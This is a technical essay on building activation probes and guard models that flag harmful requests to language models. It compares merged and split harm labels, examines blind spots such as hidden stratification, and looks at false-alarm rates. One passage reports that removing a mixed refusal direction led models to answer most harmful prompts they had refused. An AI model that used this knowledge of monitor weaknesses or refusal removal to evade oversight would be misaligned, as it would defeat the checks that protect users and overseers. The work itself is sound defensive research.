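| Harmful class | Hacking | Fraud, drugs, threats | Stalking (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking only | 0.94 (46%) | 0.62 (3%) | 0.62 (3%) |
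| Four harms, 25% each | 0.84 (18%) | 0.84 (18%) | 0.69 (5%) |
| 70% hacking, 10% each of the others | 0.94 (44%) | 0.71 (6%) | 0.66 (4%) |

Merging harms under one label makes the probe broader but less sensitive. The balanced probe detects three more harms than the hacking probe and does slightly better on stalking, but at a strict threshold it catches only 18% of hacking requests instead of 46%. The lopsided probe has the same label and definition of harm as the balanced one, yet it is nearly a hacking probe. If a designer merges categories without checking their sizes, the concept the probe learns depends on how many examples of each harm happened to be collected.

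With k harms in equal numbers, the separation is √(1 + 4/k) for a harm in the class and 1/√(1 + 4/k) for an unseen one. As k grows, the specific parts average out and leave only s, so the first separation falls toward 1 and the second rises toward 1, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76.

How much merging weakens detection depends heavily on the size of the shared part. In the example, the directions for any two harms have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. If the shared part were the larger one, with each harm's offset equal to 2s + eᵢ, the cosine similarity would be 0.8. A hacking probe would then score 0.94 on hacking and 0.90 on fraud, and a balanced merged probe would score 0.93 on all four harms and 0.91 on stalking. Merging would barely weaken detection in that case, so the angles between real harm directions are worth measuring before merging the labels.

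Averaging the harm categories preserves whatever they have in common, relative to the comparison class, and shrinks whatever differs between them. What they have in common may be something other than harm. If the fraud examples are formal emails and the threats are full of slang, formality largely cancels out, which is an advantage. But if all four harms share a form that the harmless texts lack, that difference stays at full strength while the signal specific to each harm shrinks to a quarter. Merging can therefore make a probe rely more on a shortcut common to all the harmful examples.

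### How logistic regression differs

Logistic regression does not weight every harm by its share alone. In the example above, with plenty of data, its direction is proportional to

r₁(1 − p̄₁)d₁ + … + r_K(1 − p̄_K)d_K

where p̄ᵢ is the average probability of harm that the trained probe assigns to examples of harm i. (This follows from setting the gradient of the training loss to zero when the noise is the same in every direction.) A harm that the probe detects badly has a low p̄ᵢ, so it gets more weight than its share.

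When there are equal numbers of each harm, the p̄ᵢ are all the same and the direction is again the difference of means. In the 70/10/10/10 case, with as many harmless examples as harmful ones, logistic regression has an AUROC of about 0.92 for hacking and 0.77 for each of the other harms, compared with 0.94 and 0.71 for the difference of means. Logistic regression reduces the bias towards the largest category but doesn't remove it.

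Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare the difference of means with the Fisher discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹(mean of one class − mean of the other)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within each class. If each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud and both clouds have the same covariance, logistic regression has this direction too, given unlimited data. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which, as *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) explains, activations vary strongly for reasons unrelated to the label. A merged class fits the assumption poorly, since it consists of several clouds.

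The adjustment also matters for cosines. In the example, a probe's separation on a harm is the length of dᵢ times the cosine between d and dᵢ. When the noise is uneven, the ordinary cosine predicts separation less well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied probes for different kinds of truth and found that a covariance-weighted cosine predicted a probe's AUROC on another kind almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much less well (R² = 0.56).

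The covariance matrix Σ in *Generalizable Probes* is hard to estimate because it has 2.4 to 4.7 million free parameters. The estimation errors are largest in the directions with the least variance, and inverting the matrix magnifies them. Sadeghi and Becker therefore replace Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, while a smaller one makes more use of the covariance.

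The result often changes again because data are scarce. If there are fewer examples than activation entries and a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, a logistic probe with a very weak penalty on large weights approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which Sadeghi and Becker call the maximum-margin direction. This direction depends only on the examples nearest the gap. A thousand more easy hacking requests would not move it, but a handful of fraud requests close to the harmless texts could. A category's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to its influence on such a probe, and the designer has to test each harm separately.

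### What an overall score hides

When every harm is tested against the same harmless examples, the AUROC on a mixture of harms is the average of the AUROCs for each harm, weighted by their shares of the test set. The lopsided probe in the example therefore scores 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.87 on a test set with the same 70/10/10/10 mix, while the balanced probe scores 0.84. A designer who splits one lopsided collection into training and test data would pick the lopsided probe, even though it is poor at three of the four harms. On a test set with equal numbers of each harm, the balanced probe scores higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.77.

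Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification, a term from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and a model's good average performance can hide poor performance on one of them.

Their most worrying case is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. (80% of cases had a drain, which would make the weighted average 0.91, so the three figures probably don't come from exactly the same images.) A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and have the most to gain from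 a diagnosis. A harm monitor could fail similarly if most of its hacking examples contained source code and the most dangerous requests were in plain prose.

A model can do badly even on a common subgroup. In a set of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal images, but the model detected it with an AUROC of only 0.76. The disease's signs are subtle, and the original labels had identified only 60% of the cases that a radiologist later found. Metal hardware made up just 11% of the abnormal images, yet the model detected it with an AUROC of 0.98. Rarity probably did contribute in a model for hip fractures. It found 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical ones, which were 13% of the cases.

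Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding weak subgroups:

- Someone can write a fuller list of subgroups and label the test data accordingly. This works only for subgroups that the writer thinks of.
- An expert can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains. Rare but serious failures are easy to miss this way.
- A clustering algorithm can divide the examples of one class into groups with similar internal features, and a person can then inspect the group with the most errors.

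Clustering worked well for the chest X-rays. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Clustering was much less useful for the bone X-rays, where the two clusters contained almost the same mix of conditions.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, distinguish subgroups that are inherently hard to classify because they resemble the other class from subgroups that are classified poorly because they are rare. For the second kind, they construct a family of examples in which a linear model with logistic loss gets almost every member of a rare subgroup wrong as the subgroup's share of the data approaches zero. In the same examples, a linear model trained to do well on its worst subgroup gets almost every member right. So although logistic regression gives extra weight to badly detected examples, this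 does not ensure that it will detect a harm that is very rare in the training data.

Their method, George, needs no subgroup labels. It trains an ordinary network, clusters the network's features within each class, and trains a second network to minimise the loss on its worst cluster. On four image datasets, this reduced the error rate of the worst subgroup by 22% on average. The same kind of training reduced it by 51% when given the true subgroup labels. A designer who already has labels for each harm should therefore keep them, even if the finished monitor gives only one answer. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tested automatic subgroup discovery on medical data without subgroup labels, using recorded details such as age and sex as the baseline.

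In the four-harm example, optimising for the worst-detected harm again gives equal weights and an AUROC of 0.84 for each harm. No single linear direction can do better on all four. Rebalancing can spread the drop in AUROC caused by merging evenly across the harms, but avoiding that drop takes more than one direction.

Merging labels also raises scores simply by making the task easier. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each sentence in models' written reasoning one of 16 labels for its role in harmful or safe behaviour, then merged the labels in stages. The scores below are macro F1, the average F1 across labels.

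| Method | 16 labels | 2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.46–0.50 | above 0.85 |
| Difference of means | 0.30–0.42 | 0.70–0.80 |

Part of this improvement is automatic, because mistaking one kind of harmful sentence for another counts as an error with 16 labels but not with two. A probe can therefore score high on "harmful or safe" while often confusing the kinds of harm. The linear probes did have useful information about the narrower labels, since the correct one was among their top five at least 97% of the time.

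*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a similar warning about emotions. Language models named emotions more accurately when they had fewer labels to choose from, but this doesn't prove that their activations represent broad emotions more strongly. The paper therefore also clustered the activations directly and found that recovering broad groups of emotions took far fewer clusters than recovering all 28 fine labels. If models represent harms in a similar way, their activations may contain a strong shared signal that a probe trained on the merged label could find, but this needs to be measured.

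### When labels change the activations

Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning a guard model changes the model's activations, so the labels can influence which features it computes. Narrow labels might therefore help even when the monitor only has to output "harmful" or "harmless".

The training loss shows what narrow labels add. Suppose that a classifier gives a text's correct narrow category a probability pᵢ, and that all the narrow categories in the same broad class have a combined probability P. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct category's probability, which splits into two parts:

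−log pᵢ = −log P − log(pᵢ / P)

fine loss = coarse loss + within-class loss

For example, a classifier might assign a hacking request a probability of 0.6 for hacking, 0.3 for fraud and 0.1 for harmless. The fine loss is −log 0.6 = 0.511. The coarse loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105, because the two harmful categories have a combined probability of 0.9. The within-class loss is −log(0.6/0.9) = 0.405. The coarse and within-class losses add up to the fine loss, apart from rounding. About four-fifths of the fine loss comes from uncertainty between hacking and fraud, which makes no difference to a monitor that blocks both.

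In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition to explain when narrow labels help. They trained small image classifiers to separate two broad classes, each made up of four narrower ones. One version learned only the two broad labels. The other learned all eight narrow labels, and at test time the researchers summed its probabilities within each broad class.

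Narrow labels helped when there were few training images for the size of the network. The networks trained with narrow and broad labels both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the one with narrow labels did better on new images. With more data and the same small network, broad labels worked better. The network trained with narrow labels also made more broad-class errors on its training data, which suggests that the extra distinctions made the broad classes harder to learn.

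Whether narrow labels helped also depended on how the classes were grouped. They never helped when the task was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, because a classifier can do that without learning the boundary between cats and dogs. They helped consistently when the task was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, which requires both the cat–dog and car–truck boundaries. Pirovano and colleagues use "boundary redundancy" for the mismatch between the boundaries that separate the narrow classes and those the broad task requires. They could not find a general way to measure it, but narrow labels tended to help less when a simple linear classifier already did well on the broad task.

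If that pattern extends to text, narrow harm labels may add little when the harmless examples are ordinary instructions, because a linear probe can already separate these from harmful requests almost perfectly. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones leave more room for improvement. The probe must then distinguish hacking from security work and fraud from fraud prevention, so features specific to each harm may be more useful.

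A designer doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. Pirovano and colleagues suggest training on

loss = coarse loss + β × within-class loss, with β between 0 and 1

Here β = 0 merges the labels and β = 1 uses the full narrow labels. They have not tested intermediate values.

Their results also come mostly from networks with one hidden layer. In AlexNet, a much larger image network, the relationship between size and benefit reversed again at the largest sizes. They left transformers, the design behind current language models, for later work. These experiments are a poor basis for predicting whether a guard model with billions of parameters needs narrow labels.

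Earlier experiments with larger networks were more favourable to narrow labels. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) found that narrow labels raised accuracy at separating fruit from vegetables from 89.7% to 93.2%, and dogs from cats from 92.7% to 94.7%. On three of their five datasets, training with narrow labels on less than 40% of the images beat training with broad labels on all of them. But when the task already had 20 broad classes, narrow labels made almost no difference with the full dataset (85.05% compared with 85.04%). Narrow labels also helped slightly on animals versus vehicles, a task with high boundary redundancy. This fits the finding that large networks benefit more, since the network had 11 million parameters for 50,000 images.

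### Common features and rare ones

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, offer a theoretical reason for such gains. Their model of the data resembles s + 2eᵢ. Each broad class has a common feature, each narrow class has its own feature, and all the features are at right angles to one another. Easy examples contain both kinds of feature, while hard examples contain only the narrow class's feature and some distracting noise.

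They prove that a two-layer network trained on easy examples with broad labels learns only the common feature well, because that feature is present in every example of the broad class and is enough to achieve a low loss. As the dimension of the data grows, the network's error rate approaches zero on easy test examples but stays high on hard ones. With narrow labels, the network also has to learn the feature specific to each narrow class, and both error rates approach zero. By analogy, a guard model trained on merged labels might learn the usual signs of harmful intent and miss a polite, ordinary-sounding fraud request that is recognisable only by its details.

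The theory assumes error-free labels and a hierarchy that matches real features in the data. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), adds experiments in which narrow labels worked well only when the hierarchy was meaningful and the training labels suited the final task. Dividing "harmful" into arbitrary categories would therefore probably not help.

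However, merging labels doesn't always destroy the narrower distinctions. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of an image dataset into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until it made no training errors. At this stage, the last-layer activations of examples with the same label usually form a tight cluster. The paper found two smaller clusters inside each one. Yang and colleagues reconstructed ten labels with a clustering algorithm and trained a linear classifier on them. It was over 93% accurate on the original ten classes, about as good as a network trained on all ten from the start. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

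The two studies merged very different things, which may be why this result appears to conflict with the theory of common features. Airplanes and dogs have little in common, so the network had to learn to recognise both. In Hong and colleagues' data, the narrow classes share a feature that makes their other features unnecessary. Merging hacking with hate speech may be closer to the first case, and merging hate speech with harassment closer to the second. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the activations still distinguished the merged classes, while the theory concerns a trained classifier's errors.

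Some evidence suggests that broad labels can sometimes even produce better representations. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of image networks on the same pictures, using either 2 to 64 broad classes or the usual 1,000 narrow ones. They compared the networks' activations with recordings from human and macaque brains, and with millions of human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out.

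Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class networks on the brain recordings and clearly beat them on the human judgements. The eight-class network was closer to people's judgements for 82% of the 1,854 objects. These results depended heavily on which classes were used. Most of the broad classes came from patterns in the activations of a trained network. Eight hand-made classes, based on whether something is natural or artificial, large or small, and indoor or outdoor, also worked well. Classes based on raw pixel values did worse on the brain recordings than an untrained network.

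Agreement with human similarity judgements is a different goal from catching every kind of harm. A person may judge all poisons to be similar, but a monitor needs to distinguish a recipe for poison from a safety warning. Mehta and Bonner say that fine-grained recognition requires further learning. Their results are still good evidence that a small number of labels need not produce a crude representation, so a few well-chosen harm categories may serve a guard model better than many arbitrary ones.

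### Which results apply to probes

The weighted-average rule applies exactly to any difference-of-means probe, and hidden stratification can affect any monitor with a merged label. The theories about learned features do not apply to a probe on an unchanged model, because the probe's labels can't add distinctions to the model's activations or remove them. Hong and colleagues' common feature can crowd out the others only while a network is still learning its features, and Mehta and Bonner's broad classes improved networks that they trained from scratch. If a merged probe misses fraud, the stored activations may still contain the information needed to detect it, and the designer can relabel the examples and retrain the probe with little compute.

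The loss decomposition holds for a probe with one output per harm, because it concerns only probabilities. The within-class term can then change the probe's own weights but not the model underneath, though narrow labels may still help. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Fradkin in which narrow labels improved linear classifiers on a broad task, because several linear outputs together can form a bent boundary, while a single output can form only a flat one. Narrow labels did not help classifiers that could already form bent boundaries.

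Yang and colleagues' result is relevant when a designer trains a probe on the activations of a guard model, which may separate fraud from threats internally even if it learned from a single "unsafe" label. A designer can cluster any model's stored activations to look for neglected subgroups, but Sohoni and colleagues clustered the features of networks they had trained for the task in question. A general language model's activations also reflect a text's language, length and format, so the clusters may separate English from French, or short texts from long ones, instead of fraud from threats.

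## What splitting harm into separate classes does

A designer can train separate probes for hacking, fraud, threats and other harms instead of one probe for everything harmful. Each probe can learn its own concept if the model represents these harms differently. Otherwise, they all learn the same concept, and each extra probe still needs its own training examples and adds its own false alarms.

### Fifty-five probes and almost one direction

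In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) split harm more finely than any provider's list does. They took 55 kinds of harm from the dataset CategoricalHarmfulQA, including racial hatred, employment scams, weapons and tax planning (the dataset counts personal financial advice as harmful). For each kind, they trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B with ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

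To find out how many different directions the 55 probes used, Shah and colleagues calculated an effective rank. They put the 55 weight vectors side by side in a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds a series of perpendicular directions, each accounting for as much as possible of what remains. The squared singular value σ² is the share of the vectors' total squared length, or "energy", that lies along a direction, before dividing by the total. The effective rank at a level τ is then

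K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

In the cyanide example, the two probe directions were (3, 2) and (0, 2). The best single direction accounts for 85% of their energy, so their effective rank is 1 at τ = 0.80 and 2 at τ = 0.95.

At an energy threshold of τ = 0.95, the 55 probes had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second to last. If the vectors had equal lengths and every pair had the same cosine similarity, that similarity would have to be about 0.95. In a second model, Qwen2 7B, the effective rank fell to 1 only at lower thresholds.

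It is hard to believe that tax planning and racial hatred have 95% of their harmfulness in common. A likelier explanation, which Shah and colleagues did not test, is that the shared direction comes partly from the comparison class. Every difference-of-means direction dᵢ subtracts the same comparison average. Suppose that two harms have nothing in common: measured from some central point, their averages lie a distance a away at right angles to each other, and the comparison average lies a distance b away at right angles to both. Then

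cosine(d₁, d₂) = b² / (a² + b²)

If the comparison class is as far away as the harms, the directions for two unrelated harms have a cosine of 0.5. If it is 4.4 times as far away, the cosine is 0.95. Sampling error also raises the cosine, because an unusual set of ten harmless prompts shifts all 55 directions the same way. The formula is exact only for the difference of means, but a linear probe is trained on the same contrast.

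The probes' highest-scoring words support this explanation. Shah and colleagues ran the probes on prompts from another dataset and listed the top ten words for several harms. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". These words have little to do with weapons or data theft, but they would help distinguish news-like prose from Alpaca's instructions.

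Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. They take this as a sign that a single direction doesn't fully represent each harm. That may be true, but removing a probe's direction w still leaves a difference between the class averages unless w is parallel to the difference of means. In the toxicology example, the difference of means was (0, 2) and logistic regression found (−1, 2). Removing the component of (0, 2) along (−1, 2) leaves (0.8, 0.4), which a new probe can use.

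The 55 directions also did not group by kind of harm. Shah and colleagues clustered them and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.0003. This isn't surprising if the directions are nearly parallel, since the small differences between them would then be largely noise from ten prompts.

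### Evidence that some harms stay apart

An exploratory forum report on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, used far more data and reached a different conclusion. It took 1,000 training prompts from each of the seven most common BeaverTails categories and calculated a difference-of-means direction for each category at 39 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. The direction for privacy violations stayed well apart from it, and those for hate speech and discrimination fell in between. Later instruction training moved the privacy and hate speech directions closer to the average harm direction, but they remained distinct.

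All seven categories used the same comparison class, Alpaca prompts, which would tend to make their directions look more alike, so the differences between them are more convincing than the similarities. But some of the same pattern was present before training, when the model had random weights and could not have learned anything about privacy. The differences at that stage must come from the wording or format of the prompts.

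In the forum report's control for wording, a language model rewrote the test prompts to keep their meaning but avoid the training vocabulary. At early checkpoints, this lowered the AUROC of some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even with random weights, so the rewriting had not removed every clue in the wording. The control also tested only the detection scores, not the angles between directions. Privacy's direction may therefore differ from the others partly because BeaverTails' privacy questions are phrased differently.

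A better design gives each harm its own matched comparison class, which Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. They used 11 categories from the same taxonomy as Shah and colleagues and wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each. One pair asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors and a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes indoors. They calculated a direction v for each category and a general direction g from pairs of every kind. Then they subtracted the part of v that lies along g:

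residual = v − (v·g / g·g) g

The residual is orthogonal to the general harm direction, so it contains only what is specific to the category. That could be a particular kind of harm or just the category's topic.

Park and colleagues added each category's residual to a model's activations while it processed a harmless instruction, then asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. In all three models they tested, the residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The residuals for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect. The categories ranked in much the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

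So a separate hate probe could probably learn something about harm that a general probe misses. A separate fraud probe might mostly learn to recognise the subject of fraud, which could still help send a flagged conversation to the right reviewer. The experiment is only indirect evidence about monitors, because Park and colleagues changed the activations instead of measuring how well each residual detects harmful prompts.

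In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (EACL 2026), Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues fitted a new direction for each domain and language, although the title suggests that one is enough for every harm. They generally used 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts per domain, and they argue that what counts as unsafe differs between contexts. With Llama 3.2 3B, logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.99 in finance and 0.98 in law, but only 0.80 to 0.83 on three kinds of social media. These results show that one direction often works well within a domain, but the directions for finance and hate speech could still be quite different.

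### Refusal has its own directions

Much of the research on how models represent kinds of harm studies refusal, but a model can classify a request as harmful without refusing it, and vice versa. When Park and colleagues added the hate residual to Qwen2.5 7B, the share of harmless instructions that it classified as harmful rose by 60.6 percentage points, but it refused only 1.0% of them. Adding the residual for illegal activity raised the share classified as harmful by only 5.1 points but caused more refusals, at 7.1%.

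Models also differ in what triggers refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that refusal in OLMo 3 depends on a narrow harm signal and makes little use of the model's broader representation of right and wrong, whereas refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to use the broader representation. A refusal direction is therefore a doubtful substitute for a harm probe, particularly for the kinds of harmful requests that the model tends to answer.

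Refusal is still a useful comparison, because researchers have studied its categories in more detail. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained requests for help with crime or hate speech. Others contained harmless but unanswerable prompts, such as incomplete questions or requests that treat the model as a person. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for the safety-related sets clustered together.

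Despite these angles, the directions had nearly identical effects on how often the model refused. Adding any of the 11 to Gemma 2 9B's activations made it refuse 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. The refusals differed in style. The directions from safety prompts led the model to mention harm or the law, while the direction from incomplete questions led it to express confusion briefly.

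Removing a direction gave a less uniform result. Joad and colleagues removed each direction from Gemma and counted how many previously refused harmful prompts the model then answered. Gemma answered at most 14% of them after a single direction was removed, but 81% after the removal of a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets. Removing the mixed direction also had the largest effect in Llama (70%, compared with 14% to 39% for single directions) and in Qwen (87%, compared with 1% to 74%).

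Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses to reveal its own instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.25. When they added a harmful-request direction to prompts about the model's instructions, the model still refused but used about four times as many words such as "dangerous" and "illegal".

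Khindkar and Povarova compared both kinds of refusal with the same ordinary questions, which could make the two directions look more similar. They checked for this by training a classifier to separate the two kinds directly, which it did perfectly. The two kinds therefore differ, but the shared comparison class could still explain the remaining similarity of 0.25. The directions are also imprecise because each class had only ten prompts. Two methods of fitting the same contrast, between harmful and ordinary prompts, gave directions with a cosine of only 0.68, so a cosine of 0.5 between two harm categories is weaker evidence that they differ than it first appears.

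### A shared core with specific parts

These results fit the simple model from the previous section, in which each category direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, all at right angles to each other:

dᵢ = s + uᵢ

If all the parts have length 1, the cosine between any two directions is 0.5, which is in the middle of Joad and colleagues' range. Adding any dᵢ to the activations also adds s, so every direction can cause refusal. The uᵢ part affects the style.

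The same model explains why removing a mixed direction worked so much better. Take a prompt whose activations differ from the harmless average by s + u₂. Removing the direction s + u₁ leaves

0.5s + u₂ − 0.5u₁

so half of the shared part survives, and the model may still refuse. The average of all 11 directions is s + (u₁ + … + u₁₁)/11. Removing that leaves u₂ − (u₁ + … + u₁₁)/11, which contains no s at all. The mixed direction therefore points more accurately along the shared part, as the weighted-average rule implies.

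Joad and colleagues found more direct evidence of this structure with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation vector using a few features from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active for every kind of refusal, and a larger number were each active for only one or a few kinds.

Different kinds of harmful answers also depend partly on the same weights in a model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model needs to comply with harmful requests. They scored each weight by how much the model's loss on harmful answers would rise if the weight were zero. They then left out weights that matter for ordinary tasks and set the remaining top scorers to zero, which changed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights. Zeroing the weights identified from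 malware requests also greatly reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that fit both malware and the category being tested.

However, the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. The shared mechanism is for writing harmful answers, whereas a probe that reads users' requests depends on the model recognising harm. Orgad and colleagues' result makes a shared harm signal more plausible but doesn't show that one harm probe is enough.

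The formula s + uᵢ can also describe almost any group of directions with positive cosines, including cosines that come from a shared comparison class. Park and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the specific parts matter, because each of their categories had its own comparison prompts. It also suggests that uᵢ varies a good deal in size and content, since the model treats the specific part of hate as harmful but mostly doesn't treat that of fraud as harmful.

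### Fewer examples for each probe

Splitting harm into classes divides the harmful examples among several probes. A collection of 400 harmful texts might give a merged probe 400 positives but each of four separate probes only 100. The number can fall further if annotators disagree about the category, because a text they all consider harmful may not get a majority vote for any one class.

The cost is easy to estimate for a difference-of-means probe. If activations have D entries and vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the average of n examples has a random error with a squared length of about D/n. With plenty of harmless examples, the probe's separation on harm i becomes approximately

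separation = d·dᵢ / √(|d|² + D/n)

where d is the direction that unlimited data would give. Splitting into k equal categories makes the error term k times as large. The table applies this to the two versions of the four-harm example from the previous section, with 400 harmful examples and 4,096 activation entries.

| Cosine between harm directions | AUROC, merged probe | AUROC, each separate probe on its own harm |
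|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

When the harms have little in common, separate probes are slightly better even with so few examples. When they have a lot in common, merging is clearly better, because every example helps to estimate the shared part. If the error term is much larger than |d|², the break-even point has a simple form: merging gives the higher AUROC when the cosine between harms is above

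1 / (√k + 1)

This threshold is 0.33 for four categories, 0.23 for 11 and 0.12 for 55. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are above all three, so a designer with few examples and many categories should probably merge the categories. Real activations don't vary equally in every direction and logistic regression uses data differently, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

When training each probe, the designer must also choose whether to leave out the other harms or label them 0. Leaving them out keeps the comparison class harmless. Labelling them 0 makes the hacking probe separate hacking from fraud as well as from recipes, which gives a better hacking category but weakens the shared signal. If other harms make up half of the comparison class, the difference of means loses half of the shared part s. A probe trained with the other harms labelled 0 is suited to naming the kind of harm in texts that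 another monitor has already flagged.

### False alarms from several probes

A monitor with several probes usually raises an alarm if any of them does. If each of k probes has a false-positive rate α and their mistakes are independent, the joint rate is

1 − (1 − α)^k

| Number of probes | Joint rate if each has 1% | Rate allowed for each if the joint rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% |
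| 13 | 12% | 0.077% |
| 55 | 42% | 0.018% |

If each probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and the probes err independently, a monitor with one probe for each of OpenAI's 13 moderation categories would flag 12% of harmless requests, and a monitor with 55 probes would flag 42%. Real probes make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the combined rate. Probes as nearly parallel as those of Shah and colleagues could have a combined rate not far above 1%, but together they would also catch few harmful requests that a single probe would miss.

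Designers can bring the joint false-positive rate back to 1% by making each probe stricter, but each probe then catches fewer harmful requests. In the four-harm example with a cosine of 0.2, a hacking probe alone caught 46% of hacking requests at a false-positive rate of 1%. As one of 55 independent probes, it would need a threshold 3.56 standard deviations above the harmless average instead of 2.33, and would catch only about 9%.

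Four probes are a more reasonable case. With unlimited training data and a joint false-positive rate of 1%, the separate probes together catch about 30% of each harm, compared with 18% for the merged probe. When the cosine is 0.8, both designs catch about 40%. In this example, splitting therefore helps only when the harms are quite different, and even then it recovers less than half of the recall that merging loses.

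The usual way to combine probes is the max rule, which compares the highest score with a threshold. Shah and colleagues used it to turn their 55 probes into one harm detector, then tested it on harmful prompts from HarmBench and school mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 65% across layers. In Qwen2 the detector tended to classify harmful prompts as safe because the probes fit new data poorly, even though a high score from any one of them was enough to flag a prompt.

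A single threshold also assumes that scores from different probes mean the same thing. One probe might give ordinary requests scores around 0.05 while another gives them 0.4, perhaps because its harmful examples were harder to separate. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the second probe would produce most of the false alarms. Designers can avoid this by setting a threshold tₖ for each category and flagging a text when

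maxₖ (scoreₖ − tₖ) > 0

Providers can also choose how to divide false alarms among the categories. If the rates allowed for the categories add up to 1%, the joint rate can't exceed 1%, however the probes' mistakes are related. With 13 categories, a provider could allow 0.4% for weapons of mass destruction and 0.05% for each of the others. This is an advantage of splitting, since a merged probe applies the same threshold to a nerve agent recipe and an insult.

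Setting such strict thresholds takes a lot of harmless data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,000 harmless texts produce ten false alarms on average. At 0.018%, it takes about 55,000 texts to produce ten, and a threshold based on fewer would be very uncertain. The texts should also include harmless requests that resemble each harm, because a fraud probe and a weapons probe will tend to make mistakes on different requests.

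### Letting the data choose the split

A designer doesn't have to accept the categories in a provider's list. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, trained several linear boundaries, which they call facets, using only safe and unsafe labels. Each facet k has a direction φₖ and a threshold ξₖ. For a text with features f, calculated from the model's activations, the rule is

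safe if φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every k; unsafe if any facet is violated

The safe texts then lie inside a polytope, a region with flat sides called facets. During training, a safe example must be on the inner side of every facet by some margin, while an unsafe example only has to be on the outer side of the one facet to which the algorithm assigns it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) explains that this is the max rule applied to several probes at once.

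Suppose one of two facets initially scores hacking requests slightly higher than the other does, and the other scores threats slightly higher. A simple assignment rule sends each unsafe example to the facet that scores it highest. Training then improves the first facet on hacking and the second on threats, which makes the next assignment more clear-cut. Because every safe example must satisfy both facets, training also discourages false alarms from the two combined. With separately trained probes, the designer accounts for combined false alarms only when setting thresholds.

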